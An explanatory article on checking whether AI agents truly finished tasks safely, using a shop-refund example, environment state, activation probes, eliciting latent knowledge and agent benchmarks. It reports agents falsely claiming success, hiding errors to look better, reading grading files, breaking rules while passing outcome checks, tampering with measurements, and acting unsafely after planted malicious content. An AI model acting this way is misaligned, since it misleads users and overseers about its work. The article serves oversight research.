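# Verifying AI agents' task completion and safety by inspecting internal state

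## What counts as internal state

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, software that can look up a record, edit a file, issue a payment or run a command. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do research, often with nobody watching each step. When an agent stops, it writes a message describing what it did. Verifying its work means checking whether that message is true and whether the agent did anything else along the way. Most of the evidence is in the software the agent acted on, the record of its steps, and the numbers the model computed while it ran.

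Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent to refund order 1042 and change nothing else. The agent replies that it has processed the refund, but the shop's database shows no refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this a false success, which means the agent says the task is done but the state of the software shows that it isn't. The customer has no reason to doubt the reply until the money fails to arrive.

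### How an agent runs

The agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model cannot access the database directly. A surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, passes text to the model and carries out the tool calls it produces. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

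*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the shop's agent would work in much the same way. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, and the customer's message. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as the name of a lookup tool and the number 1042. For a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the full prompt back to the model. The prompt now contains the order's price and payment method, and the model may then call the refund tool. A run can repeat this loop hundreds of times. It ends when the model produces a message with no further tool call, and the harness returns control to the user.

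Nothing in that loop checks the model's last message against the database. The model generates "I have processed your refund" from the text so far, and the loop stops whether or not the sentence is true. The refund tool may have returned an error and the model continued anyway, or the model may never have called the tool. The tool may also have accepted the request and queued it, and the request failed an hour later.

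This would be less likely in a fixed workflow. Anthropic distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own steps, from workflows, in which a programmer sets the steps in code. A programmer can write a workflow so that the confirmation goes out only after the refund step has succeeded. With an agent, someone has to examine the run to learn which steps happened.

### Where the evidence lies

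Evidence about the refund can lie in four places.

| Place | Who writes it | Who can normally read it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final message | The model | The customer and the shop | What the agent claims |
| Transcript | The user, the model and the tools, with the harness keeping the record | The shop; the model's provider, if it keeps a copy | Which steps the agent took and what the tools returned |
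| Environment state | The services the agent acts on, the agent itself, and anyone else with write access | Whoever owns the service | What is now the case |
| Model internals | The model, as a by-product of running | Whoever runs the model | What information the model was processing as it produced each token |

The final message is the easiest of these to get, but it is the weakest evidence because the model under examination wrote it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) covers an analysis of code review by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. The agent submits its own account of what it did and why along with the code, and reviewers who read that account still tend to go along with it. The message does establish what the agent told the customer, which is needed to tell a false success from what Advani calls an honest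 failure. The refund is missing in both cases, but in an honest failure the agent admits that it could not issue it.

The transcript, which papers also call a trajectory, is the record of the run. It includes the instructions, tool calls, tool results, messages and, if someone kept it, the written reasoning that many models produce step by step before they act. The customer wrote the request, the model wrote the calls and the reasoning, and the shop's software generated the tool results. The tool results deserve the most weight in deciding whether the refund happened, because the model did not write them. But a tool result only shows what a service returned at one moment, and in the case of the failed queue it would look like a success.

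Written reasoning is more relevant to why the agent acted as it did. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that overseers can search this text for an intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that they will miss some misbehaviour. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

The shop's engineers can normally see the parts of a transcript that pass through their own harness (messages, calls and results), but they may not see the reasoning. In Bolin's example, OpenAI's servers return a readable summary of the reasoning along with an encrypted block that OpenAI can decrypt. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads the whole history, including chains of thought. Once the prompt grows past a set length in a long run, Codex compacts it by replacing the full history with a shorter list of items, so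 a complete record requires a separately saved copy of the earlier text. Using a bank's agents as an example, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost the bank too much, and that the records are spread over parties who do not share them.

Environment state means the contents of the files, databases, accounts and services that the agent can change. Anthropic distinguishes it from the transcript using the example of a flight-booking agent, whose transcript may end by saying the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Test suites check environment state in whatever form the task leaves it. WebArena, which sets agents tasks in a web browser, checks a site's records to confirm that an order went through, because a confirmation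 page can appear even if no order went through. OSWorld gives agents a whole desktop computer and uses scripts to inspect files, application settings and databases.

A database can also contain the agent's own claims. In AppWorld, a test suite for personal apps such as email and payments, agents can finish a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field. Advani treats that field as the agent's claim and uses separate tests of what changed to determine the actual outcome. If the shop's agent had typed "refund issued" into the notes on order 1042, the note would be part of the environment state, but it would be no better evidence of a refund than the agent's final message. The relevant evidence is the entry that the payment software writes.

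The shop can query that entry. The customer can't, but can eventually check a bank statement. The final state alone doesn't show what changed during the run or who changed it. Finding the changes requires a copy of the database from before the run, which a program can compare with the final state to produce a state diff, a list of every difference. Even then, the agent may not have made every change, because staff and other customers write to the same tables. The final state also doesn't show steps that change nothing. Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent that checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, but checks the tool calls to see whether the agent verified the customer's identity.

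Model internals are the numbers a model computes while it runs, chiefly its activations. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers that one layer produces at one token. A model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers in each activation would produce about 9.6 billion numbers over a run of 20,000 tokens. Nobody can read these by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether the text the model is producing is deceptive. A probe can't find the missing refund, but it might help distinguish an agent that lost track of a failed call from one that misled the customer, since the database looks the same in both cases.

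Only whoever runs a model can record its activations. A shop that rents a model through an online interface only sends and receives text. It could read the activations if it ran a model with published weights on its own machines. Outside examiners of a closed model need the developer's consent to do this. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside assessors model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and other internal material as required for each evaluation, according to terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, is to analyse model internals.

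### Two senses of the term

People who build environments for agents use "internal state" to mean the state of the system the agent acts on, while people who study models use the term differently. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, describes an environment that executes each valid tool call and then updates its internal state. *SENTINEL* treats a run as a sequence that starts with the user's request, $x$, and the environment's initial state, $s_0$. Each step $t$ adds the agent's output, $a_t$ (a message or a tool call), and what comes back, $o_t$. The sequence ends with the environment's state after the last step, $s_T$. In the refund case, neither $s_0$ nor $s_T$ contains a refund for order 1042, whatever the steps in between contain. The agent sees each $a_t$ and $o_t$ but learns about the environment's state only through what the tools return.

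That sequence does not include the activations, which are what an interpretability researcher means by internal state. Inspecting an agent's internal state can therefore mean inspecting the database or the activations, and the two require different access. A database query returns a fact about order 1042, while a probe of the activations returns a score that someone has to interpret.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent at work as a system $S = (M, H, E, U)$, made up of the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. In this notation, the state of the database belongs to $E$ and the activations to $M$, while the transcript builds up in $H$. These categories can overlap. Zhu and Cai count an agent's memory store as part of the harness, but if the agent can write to that store, its contents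 are also environment state for anyone checking what the agent changed.

Some monitoring systems read internal state in both senses. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose first layer consists of activation probes. In the next layer, according to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI, a model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent then reads the full history and can run its own code. For sensitive work, a last layer compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry from the agent's environment.

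### Two questions about a run

The missing refund shows that the agent did not complete the task, but not whether it changed anything it should not have. The agent may have cancelled order 1042, altered the delivery address, or refunded order 1024 by mistake. Each of these would be a side effect, a change the agent made that the task did not call for. An agent can also complete the task and still cause a side effect, for example by refunding the correct amount but also cancelling a subscription that the customer wanted to keep.

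Practitioners make the same distinction. Anthropic reports that Descript, a company whose agent edits videos, built tests for whether the agent avoided breaking things and did what the user asked, and also whether it did it well. Zhu and Cai's definition of "verifiable" covers both questions, since it requires that people can check success, compliance with policy and important side effects using evidence outside the model's own narrative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the broader concept of monitorability. *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how far people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

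The second question is harder to state precisely. "Change nothing else" can't be taken literally, because a shop's software will log the conversation and the agent may have to mark the support ticket as resolved. Someone has to decide which other changes are expected. Some harm also leaves the database unchanged. If the agent looked up another customer's address and repeated it in the chat, only the transcript would show the leak.

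### Measuring a verifier

A verifier is a program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded or did harm. Three numbers describe how often verifiers make mistakes.

Suppose a verifier gives each of nine runs of the refund agent a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Four runs are false successes, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. In the other five, the refund went through and nothing else changed, and these score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The shop flags every run above 0.5. Recall is the share of real cases that the verifier catches, here three out of four, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here one out of five, or 20%. If the shop lowers the threshold to 0.25, recall rises to 100% and the false alarm rate to 40%.

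AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case, here a false success, scores above a random negative case, here a sound run. Four false successes and five sound runs make 20 pairs. The false successes at 0.9 and 0.8 score above all five sound runs, the one at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. The false success therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

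The rarity of bad runs doesn't affect AUROC or the other two rates, but it greatly affects the workload of the person who reads the flags. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds, 100 of them false successes, and keeps the threshold at 0.5. At the same rates, the verifier catches 75 of the 100 but also flags 1,980 sound runs, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct. Such a verifier can still be useful as a first filter if something more careful reads what it flags. OpenAI uses its activation probes this way. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that the company sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. It also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag, to look for what they missed.

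## Why outputs alone cannot settle whether a task was done safely

Some of a verifier's mistakes come from poor reasoning, and a better model or a more careful person would avoid them. Others happen because a good run and a bad run look identical to the verifier, so no amount of reasoning can distinguish them. For example, the refund agent's final message can read the same whether or not the refund exists. We can work out exactly which questions a given piece of evidence can settle.

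### What an observation can decide

Write $z$ for everything that is true of a run, including what happened in the shop's database, and $q(z)$ for the part the verifier sees. The function $q$ is called the observation function. A property $f$ gives each $z$ the answer yes or no. For example, $f$ could be "a refund for order 1042 exists". Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proves that a verifier can decide $f$ from $q$ without error exactly when situations that look alike always have the same answer:

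$$q(z) = q(z') \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(z')$$

The result follows because a verifier that sees only $q(z)$ must treat two situations with the same $q(z)$ the same way, so if their true answers differ, it can't be right about both. Conversely, if situations with the same $q(z)$ always share an answer, a table that lists the right answer for each observation would never be wrong. Huang adds that the result guarantees only that such a table exists, not that anyone can compute it.

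Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives the example of an agent that requests a change, such as a refund, and gets back only a timeout. The payment service may have issued the refund and its reply got lost, or the refund may never have gone through. A verifier that reads only the transcript sees the same timeout either way. If the refund went through in 90% of these timeouts, a verifier that always answers "refunded" is right 90% of the time, and even a far more capable verifier can't do better unless the transcripts contain some other clue.

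The agent has the same problem, because a retry could refund the customer twice and giving up could leave the customer with nothing. Wang describes two remedies. The agent can query the status to find out which state it is in, or the payment service can treat a repeated request as the same request, which makes a retry safe even if the agent doesn't know the state. Wang tested such changes with three families of models, keeping the task, the failure and the model fixed. Interfaces that safely handled repeated or outdated requests cut duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. Letting agents verify the result cut false final claims by 27.8 points, though this benefit varied greatly between models.

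A verifier's guesses can also become less reliable if developers train the agent on them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of runs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In their example, an agent installs software and can discard the error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a broken one 0, and people who see no errors think it 70% likely that the installation worked. A failed installation then scores 0 if the errors are visible and 0.7 if the agent discards them. Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training favours an agent that does worse than the best possible one, that agent makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices actual performance to make a good impression, or both. The proof assumes that what people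 see depends only on the state, and that they choose fairly rationally given their beliefs.

### Three kinds of property

Checking the three kinds of property requires different information about a run. A property of the final state requires only that state, $s_T$, a property of the change from start to finish requires the initial and final states, $(s_0, s_T)$, and a property of the whole history requires the full sequence of steps in between.

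| Kind of property | Example | Evidence needed | Why less evidence fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | A refund for order 1042 exists | $s_T$ | The transcript can show a timeout whether or not the refund exists |
| Before and after | No order has disappeared | $s_0$ and $s_T$ | A deleted order and an order that never existed leave the same final database |
| History | The agent never read the stored card numbers | Every read and write, in order | Reading a number changes nothing in the database |

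Suppose the refund agent gives itself access to the card numbers, reads one, and then removes its access. The database is the same at the end as at the start, just as if the agent had never touched the card numbers. By Huang's result, comparing snapshots from the start and end can't settle whether the agent read one.

If the database logs every read, a snapshot of the final state that includes the log can show whether the agent read the card numbers. This works only if the agent can't edit the log and the log covers every way to access them.

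Wang gives one score for whether the agent reached the requested final state and another for whether the run followed the rules from start to finish. An agent that declines to issue a refund because someone has withdrawn its authority fails on the first score and passes on the second.

An agent can pass a check of the outcome even though it broke the rules along the way. Huang examined 456 published runs of agents serving telecom customers in τ²-bench, a test suite for customer-service agents. In one run, the agent read that the contract for a phone line had ended but restored the line anyway, and it passed because the benchmark checked only the outcome. In another, the agent read twice that a customer had data left, told the customer so, and then sold them a top-up meant for customers who had run out. The benchmark failed 231 of the 456 runs. When Huang added a program that checked the logged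 steps against the telecom company's rules, the number of flagged runs rose to 391.

A log of events also has limits. Huang distinguishes the rule "never restore a line after a record shows that its contract has ended" from "never restore a line whose contract has actually ended". A complete log of the agent's steps is enough to show whether it followed the first rule, but whether it followed the second also depends on whether the company's records were correct and up to date.

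The usual transcript also leaves out some of what an agent did. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that when an agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, the transcript may show a single command and none of the files the script opened. Their system records the requests that the agent and every program it starts make to the operating system. They ran coding agents three times on each of 77 tasks and looked at the tasks where all three runs passed the tests. In 18% of these cases the agent did things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it read the files used for grading, which would leave no trace in the result that the tests examined.

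### The choice of baseline

A before-and-after comparison shows what changed, but it doesn't show what the agent changed. Researchers have studied this problem mostly as a question of how to train agents to avoid side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

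Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. The baseline can be the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues use a simulated sushi restaurant to show that an agent's measured side effects depend on the baseline used for comparison. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the customer eats it. The dish is then permanently gone compared with the starting state, but the same thing would have happened without the agent. In their experiments, penalties based on the starting state led the agent to take the dish off the belt.

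Someone who reads a state diff of the shop's database faces the same choice. If another customer buys the last umbrella while the agent is processing the refund, the diff lists the sale, and a verifier that compares only with the starting state could attribute it to the agent. Such a verifier could also miss an effect the agent did have. If the shop's software was due to ship order 1050 at noon and the agent stopped it, order 1050 looks the same before and after. Only a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing shows that it prevented a shipment.

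That comparison is harder to make because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agent. In a test environment, an engineer can reset the database and let the same period pass with the agent absent, but this isn't possible in a live shop. The shop can record which account made each change. That record would show that the agent didn't make the umbrella sale, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the agent had prevented something.

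Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Krakovna, posting as Vika, responds to a similar concern by saying that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and that its purpose is to filter out changes the agent did not cause.

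The inaction baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own work. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase will fall off a conveyor belt and break unless the agent removes it. Because the vase would break if the agent did nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent learns to collect its reward for saving the vase and then put it back on the belt. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, but it also removes any incentive to clean up. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and has no reason to close it, although the wind may then knock over a vase inside. They conclude that no available baseline allows desirable undoing while ruling out the undesirable kind. A verifier has to make the same distinction. A refund agent that removes its own temporary access has cleaned up properly,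 but one that cancels the refund after the shop has checked it has undone the task.

The measure $d$ also matters, because some changes are worse than others. If it asks only whether the baseline state can still be reached, then permanently deleting one record scores the same as deleting a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss over every possible state. If there are $N$ of these, $x_1$ to $x_N$, the measure is:

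$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\{0,\; R(s'; x_i) - R(s; x_i)\}$$

$R(s; x_i)$ measures how easily the agent can reach state $x_i$ from the actual state $s$, and $R(s'; x_i)$ measures the same from the baseline state $s'$. The penalty grows as the agent's actions put more states out of reach. This works in a small simulated grid, but nobody could list every possible state of a company's database.

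### Eliciting latent knowledge

When the environment gives a verifier ambiguous evidence, the model that acted might contain the missing information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, develops this idea using the example of an AI that operates a high-security vault to protect a diamond. A model called the predictor predicts what the camera will show next from camera footage and a possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such footage.

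Some of those actions may be too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake. The camera shows what looks like a diamond in both cases, so people can't tell from the footage alone whether the diamond is safe. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a way to fool them all.

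They propose instead to use what the predictor has worked out. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must in some way represent the fake. They would add a part called a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge, and hope that it also answers correctly when they don't know the answer.

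Two different reporters would perform perfectly in that training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe. They give the same answers whenever people understand what happened. But after a theft that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

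Under Huang's result, reading the predictor's internals adds information to the observation, so the real diamond and the fake no longer look alike. A rule that tells them apart may then exist, but the training data isn't enough to determine which rule that is.

Christiano and colleagues test each possible fix by looking for a case where it would fail. One fix is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could invent. That reporter would still miss tricks based on physics that no human understands. Another fix is to use AI assistants to teach people more about the world, but training a predictor may uncover facts with less computation than any assistant would need to explain them. The Alignment Research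 Center's *ELK prize results* cover a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internals. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the internals as a source of randomness to choose between answers that a person would find plausible.

These counterexamples establish that training could produce a bad reporter. They don't establish that it usually would, which is a question for experiments.

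### Measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) made the vault problem testable in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four datasets in which several measurements are meant to indicate whether an outcome occurred. Each dataset has a trusted set of simple cases, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, where they are sometimes all positive even though the outcome didn't occur. A detector has to distinguish these fake positives from real positives, where the measurements are all positive and the outcome did occur, without having seen the true answers for the untrusted set.

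One dataset recreates the vault in short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, and lines of code labelled "protector" and "robber" then alter the list. The program prints three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's text description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the code removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

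The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements and looked for information about the true outcome in the models' activations. One method trains a probe to detect disagreement between the measurements. The theory is that disagreement is a sign of failed tampering, and that successful tampering may look similar inside the model. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random real positive scores higher than a random fake one.

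Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. On a dataset of stories about an AI that must earn a profit and may deceive its auditors, the disagreement probe did best but was far from perfect. Some simpler methods scored below 0.5 on this dataset, worse than guessing. On a dataset about whether computer programs are correct, where the measurements are test results, no method did nearly as well as a classifier trained on the true answers, and even that classifier did poorly.

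These results show that a model trained only to predict measurements can contain usable information about what the measurements miss. They are weaker evidence about agents that tamper on their own initiative, because Roger and colleagues created the discrepancies themselves. The models were also small (350 million to 7 billion parameters). The program-correctness dataset is closest to ordinary coding work, but its prompts unrealistically showed the model the tests.

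### When the model doesn't know

Reading a model's internals can reveal only what the model represents. If the queued refund fails an hour after the agent reports success, even a perfect reporter would report that the refund went through, because the agent's last activation came before the failure. Christiano and colleagues accept that a direct translator will answer wrongly when the predictor itself is mistaken. They count an answer as a failure of their method only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model knows this.

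The vault is a favourable case because its predictor is good at working out what actions lead to. But a refund agent that never checked the database may have no internal representation of whether the refund exists. Every method scored low on program correctness, which is consistent with this. The models had trouble even predicting the test results, and Roger and colleagues give weak prediction of both the tests and the true answers as the main reason for the low scores.

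It can also be hard to establish what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a prompt sometimes appears to change a model's beliefs rather than just induce it to lie. If the shop's instructions wrongly state that every accepted refund has already reached the customer, the agent's false message may be an honest mistake. In that case, a detector for statements the model believes to be false should not flag the message, even though the customer has not received the refund. Smith and colleagues add that there may be no definite answer to what current models believe. Christiano and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by asking about the diamond rather than the model's intentions, but their definition of failure still depends on what the model knows.

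Even if the predictor's knowledge is correct, people may not be able to read it. In a simple case, it might store what is at each point in the room, and a short calculation would find the diamond. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the predictor describes the world in terms that include nothing like a diamond or a robber. They call this an ontology mismatch, and none of the training strategies in their report overcomes it.

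Later experiments give some reason to think that models often represent facts in a readable way. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) showed that simple probes could recover correct answers from activations even when a model's output was wrong. Researchers are also trying to get this information out through training. *Split Personality Training* adds a second persona with access to the model's internal states, while *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will later behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, which its executive director describes in *returning to arc* as a way to detect and correct misalignment.

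## Automatic checks of the final state in agent tests

A state check is a fixed program that runs after the agent has stopped and tests whether stated facts hold in the environment. For example, a program that queries a shop's database can determine whether a refund exists even if the agent never looked. Many agent benchmarks (sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) use state checks to decide whether the agent succeeded.

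### From reset to verdict

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes the procedure for ThinkingBox, a test environment for agents that do customer-service and office work. For the refund it would go as follows. The harness starts a fresh copy of the shop's software and loads a fixed set of records, in which order 1042 has no refund. A second language model plays the customer, who gives the order number only if the agent asks for it. The agent talks to the customer and calls tools that act on the copy. When the conversation ends, the harness reads the records through an interface that the agent can't see, and a program compares them with what the task requires. The harness then destroys the copy, so the next run starts from the same records.

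Nobody else writes to the copy, so the problem of the umbrella bought by another customer does not arise. The agent therefore caused any difference from the starting state, except for changes the software was due to make by itself.

The program can compare the final database with a target database, or it can run a list of assertions, each a yes-or-no test of one fact. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the research paper on ThinkingBox, write the verdict as a product:

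$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i(s_T, e, \rho)$$

Here $s_T$ is the final state, $e$ the changes the harness extracted, $\rho$ the transcript, and $c_i$ is 1 if assertion $i$ holds and 0 if it doesn't. Because the $c_i$ are multiplied, a run passes only if all $m$ assertions hold.

Suppose the refund task requires a refund of £40 and a resolved support ticket, and the records look like this after a run:

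| Record | Before | After | Assertion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds for order 1042 | None | One, for £40 | Exactly one refund, for £40 | Pass |
| Support ticket | Open | Open | Status is "resolved" | Fail |
| Customer's coffee subscription | Active | Cancelled | None | Only a full state diff catches this |
| Order 1042, time of last update | 09:12 | 09:47 | None | Expected change, which the diff can ignore |

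The run fails because the ticket is still open. If the agent had resolved the ticket, both assertions would hold and the run would pass, even though the customer has lost a subscription. To catch the lost subscription, the test would have to check records that aren't mentioned in the task.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for 224 tasks on replicas of workplace services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Its harness makes a state diff of all the tables. Each assertion specifies an expected change's type (a row added, deleted or updated), table, values and number of affected rows. Under the harness's closed-world rule, every change in the diff must either match an assertion or involve only fields on an ignore list, such as timestamps. Any other change fails the task, so the cancelled subscription would fail the refund run even with the ticket resolved.

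Even a full diff covers only what the replica stores. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications, analytics and caching out of their replicas because the agent can't see them. If the refund agent's actions triggered a misleading email to another customer, a diff of such a replica would not list the email.

### Target databases and assertions

τ-bench, which dates from 2024, sets customer-service tasks at a simulated airline and a simulated shop. For each task, its developers recorded a correct sequence of tool calls. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), that sequence defines the target state, and the agent succeeds if the conversation ends in an equivalent state, whatever calls it made on the way. The benchmark can also check particular actions or messages, but most tasks leave those checks out of the main score.

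Researchers disagree about how much this comparison covers. Pysklo and colleagues say that τ-bench checks only the target state and misses changes to unrelated records. But Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, report that database matching penalised any change, as a comparison of the entire database would.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools that change the environment. The final state then depends on both parties, so a failed check may not be the agent's fault. The current version, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026, according to Barres's website. Harbor's *tau3-bench* lists 375 tasks in four domains.

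AppWorld's developers wrote the assertions in its tests by hand. AppWorld has nine simulated apps, 101 database tables and 750 tasks, according to *ProST* (2025). *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an extension in which the agent may have to consult the user, describes the tests as comparing the initial and final databases to check that all the expected changes occurred and no unexpected ones did. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. Abrich (2026) explains in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* that this task's tests check which tables changed, whether the agent altered or deleted any existing request, and whether each new request matches a share that someone owes.

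ThinkingBox, which has 507 tasks in five business domains, combines these methods. In one task, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. In the correct final database, called the golden state, the booking includes the request and the support ticket is marked as solved. The test computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the database's contents, and compares it with the hash of the golden state. This comparison covers everything in the database but, unlike a diff, doesn't show which record is wrong. A language model then checks one narrow point, whether the agent's reply said that the room depends on availability. Li and colleagues use such checks in 30 of the tasks and test the others by state alone.

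The harness can restore the same starting records, so researchers can also rerun a task to test whether a success is repeatable. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its runs and passed all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks. If every run had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have passed all 20 on only about 0.03% of tasks, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks it handles dependably. Kimi-K3 passed 57.4% of its runs but passed all 20 on only 17.6% of tasks, so a single pass by Kimi-K3 is probably weaker evidence that it would succeed again than a single pass by Claude Opus 5.

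### Separate verdicts for harm and completion

A single pass-or-fail verdict does not show whether a failed run did harm, such as cancelling a subscription, or only left the task undone, such as not issuing a refund. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives separate verdicts on harm and completion for coding agents. Each of its 212 tasks contains a trap, such as a software package whose installation script sends out credentials (the credentials are fake and the receiving server is local). The transcript may not show that the credentials were sent, but the server's log does. The checking programs therefore read logs as well as files and databases, and some run the code that the agent delivered.

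If a program verifies that a run caused harm, the run counts as compromised, even if the agent finished the task or later refused to continue. A harmless run counts as completed or incomplete, or as stopped if the task had no safe way to finish. If safety evidence is missing or the checking program fails, the outcome is unresolved and earns no safety credit. In Huang's terms, a missing log looks the same whether or not credentials leaked, so nobody can infer from it that the run was safe.

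An agent can also avoid harm because it can't do the work. Feng and colleagues pair every task with a "capability twin", which requires the same work without the trap. A task enters the safety score only if the agent passes its twin in all four attempts. With $E$ as the set of these tasks, and $z_{i,k} = 1$ if attempt $k$ at task $i$ caused harm, the score is:

$$\mathrm{ASR@4} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \in E} \max_{k=1,\dots,4} z_{i,k}$$

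Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Claude Code harness, passed 92.0% of the twins and did harm in at least one of four attempts on 20.9% of the eligible tasks. In the Codex harness, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed 97.2% of the twins, but by the same measure Qwen3.8-Max did harm on 24.3% of tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol on 63.6%. Competence at the work is evidently a poor guide to safety. Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex without their usual permission checks, so the rates may not apply to agents under stricter settings.

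One run shows why the check has to inspect the environment. The agent suspected that a program was harmful, so it tested the program on copied files in a folder it called a sandbox. It then rejected the program and finished the task another way. But the folder didn't restrict where the program could write, and the checker found ten junk files in the real workspace.

In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents both act unsafely and complete their task. They made 328 cases by planting malicious content in office-style tasks, through channels such as uploaded files, web pages and stored memory. They ran each case once with every combination of four harnesses and five models, for a total of 6,560 runs. In 4,461 runs (68.0%), the agent did something defined in advance as unsafe for that case. In 4,344 of these, it also completed the task.

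Their totals imply that about 71% of the completed runs were unsafe, compared with about 28% of the unfinished ones. This may be because an agent that stops early has less opportunity to do harm. In 810 of the completed but unsafe runs, the automatic classification of evidence found no sign of the problem in the delivered result, so a person who inspected only that result would probably have accepted it.

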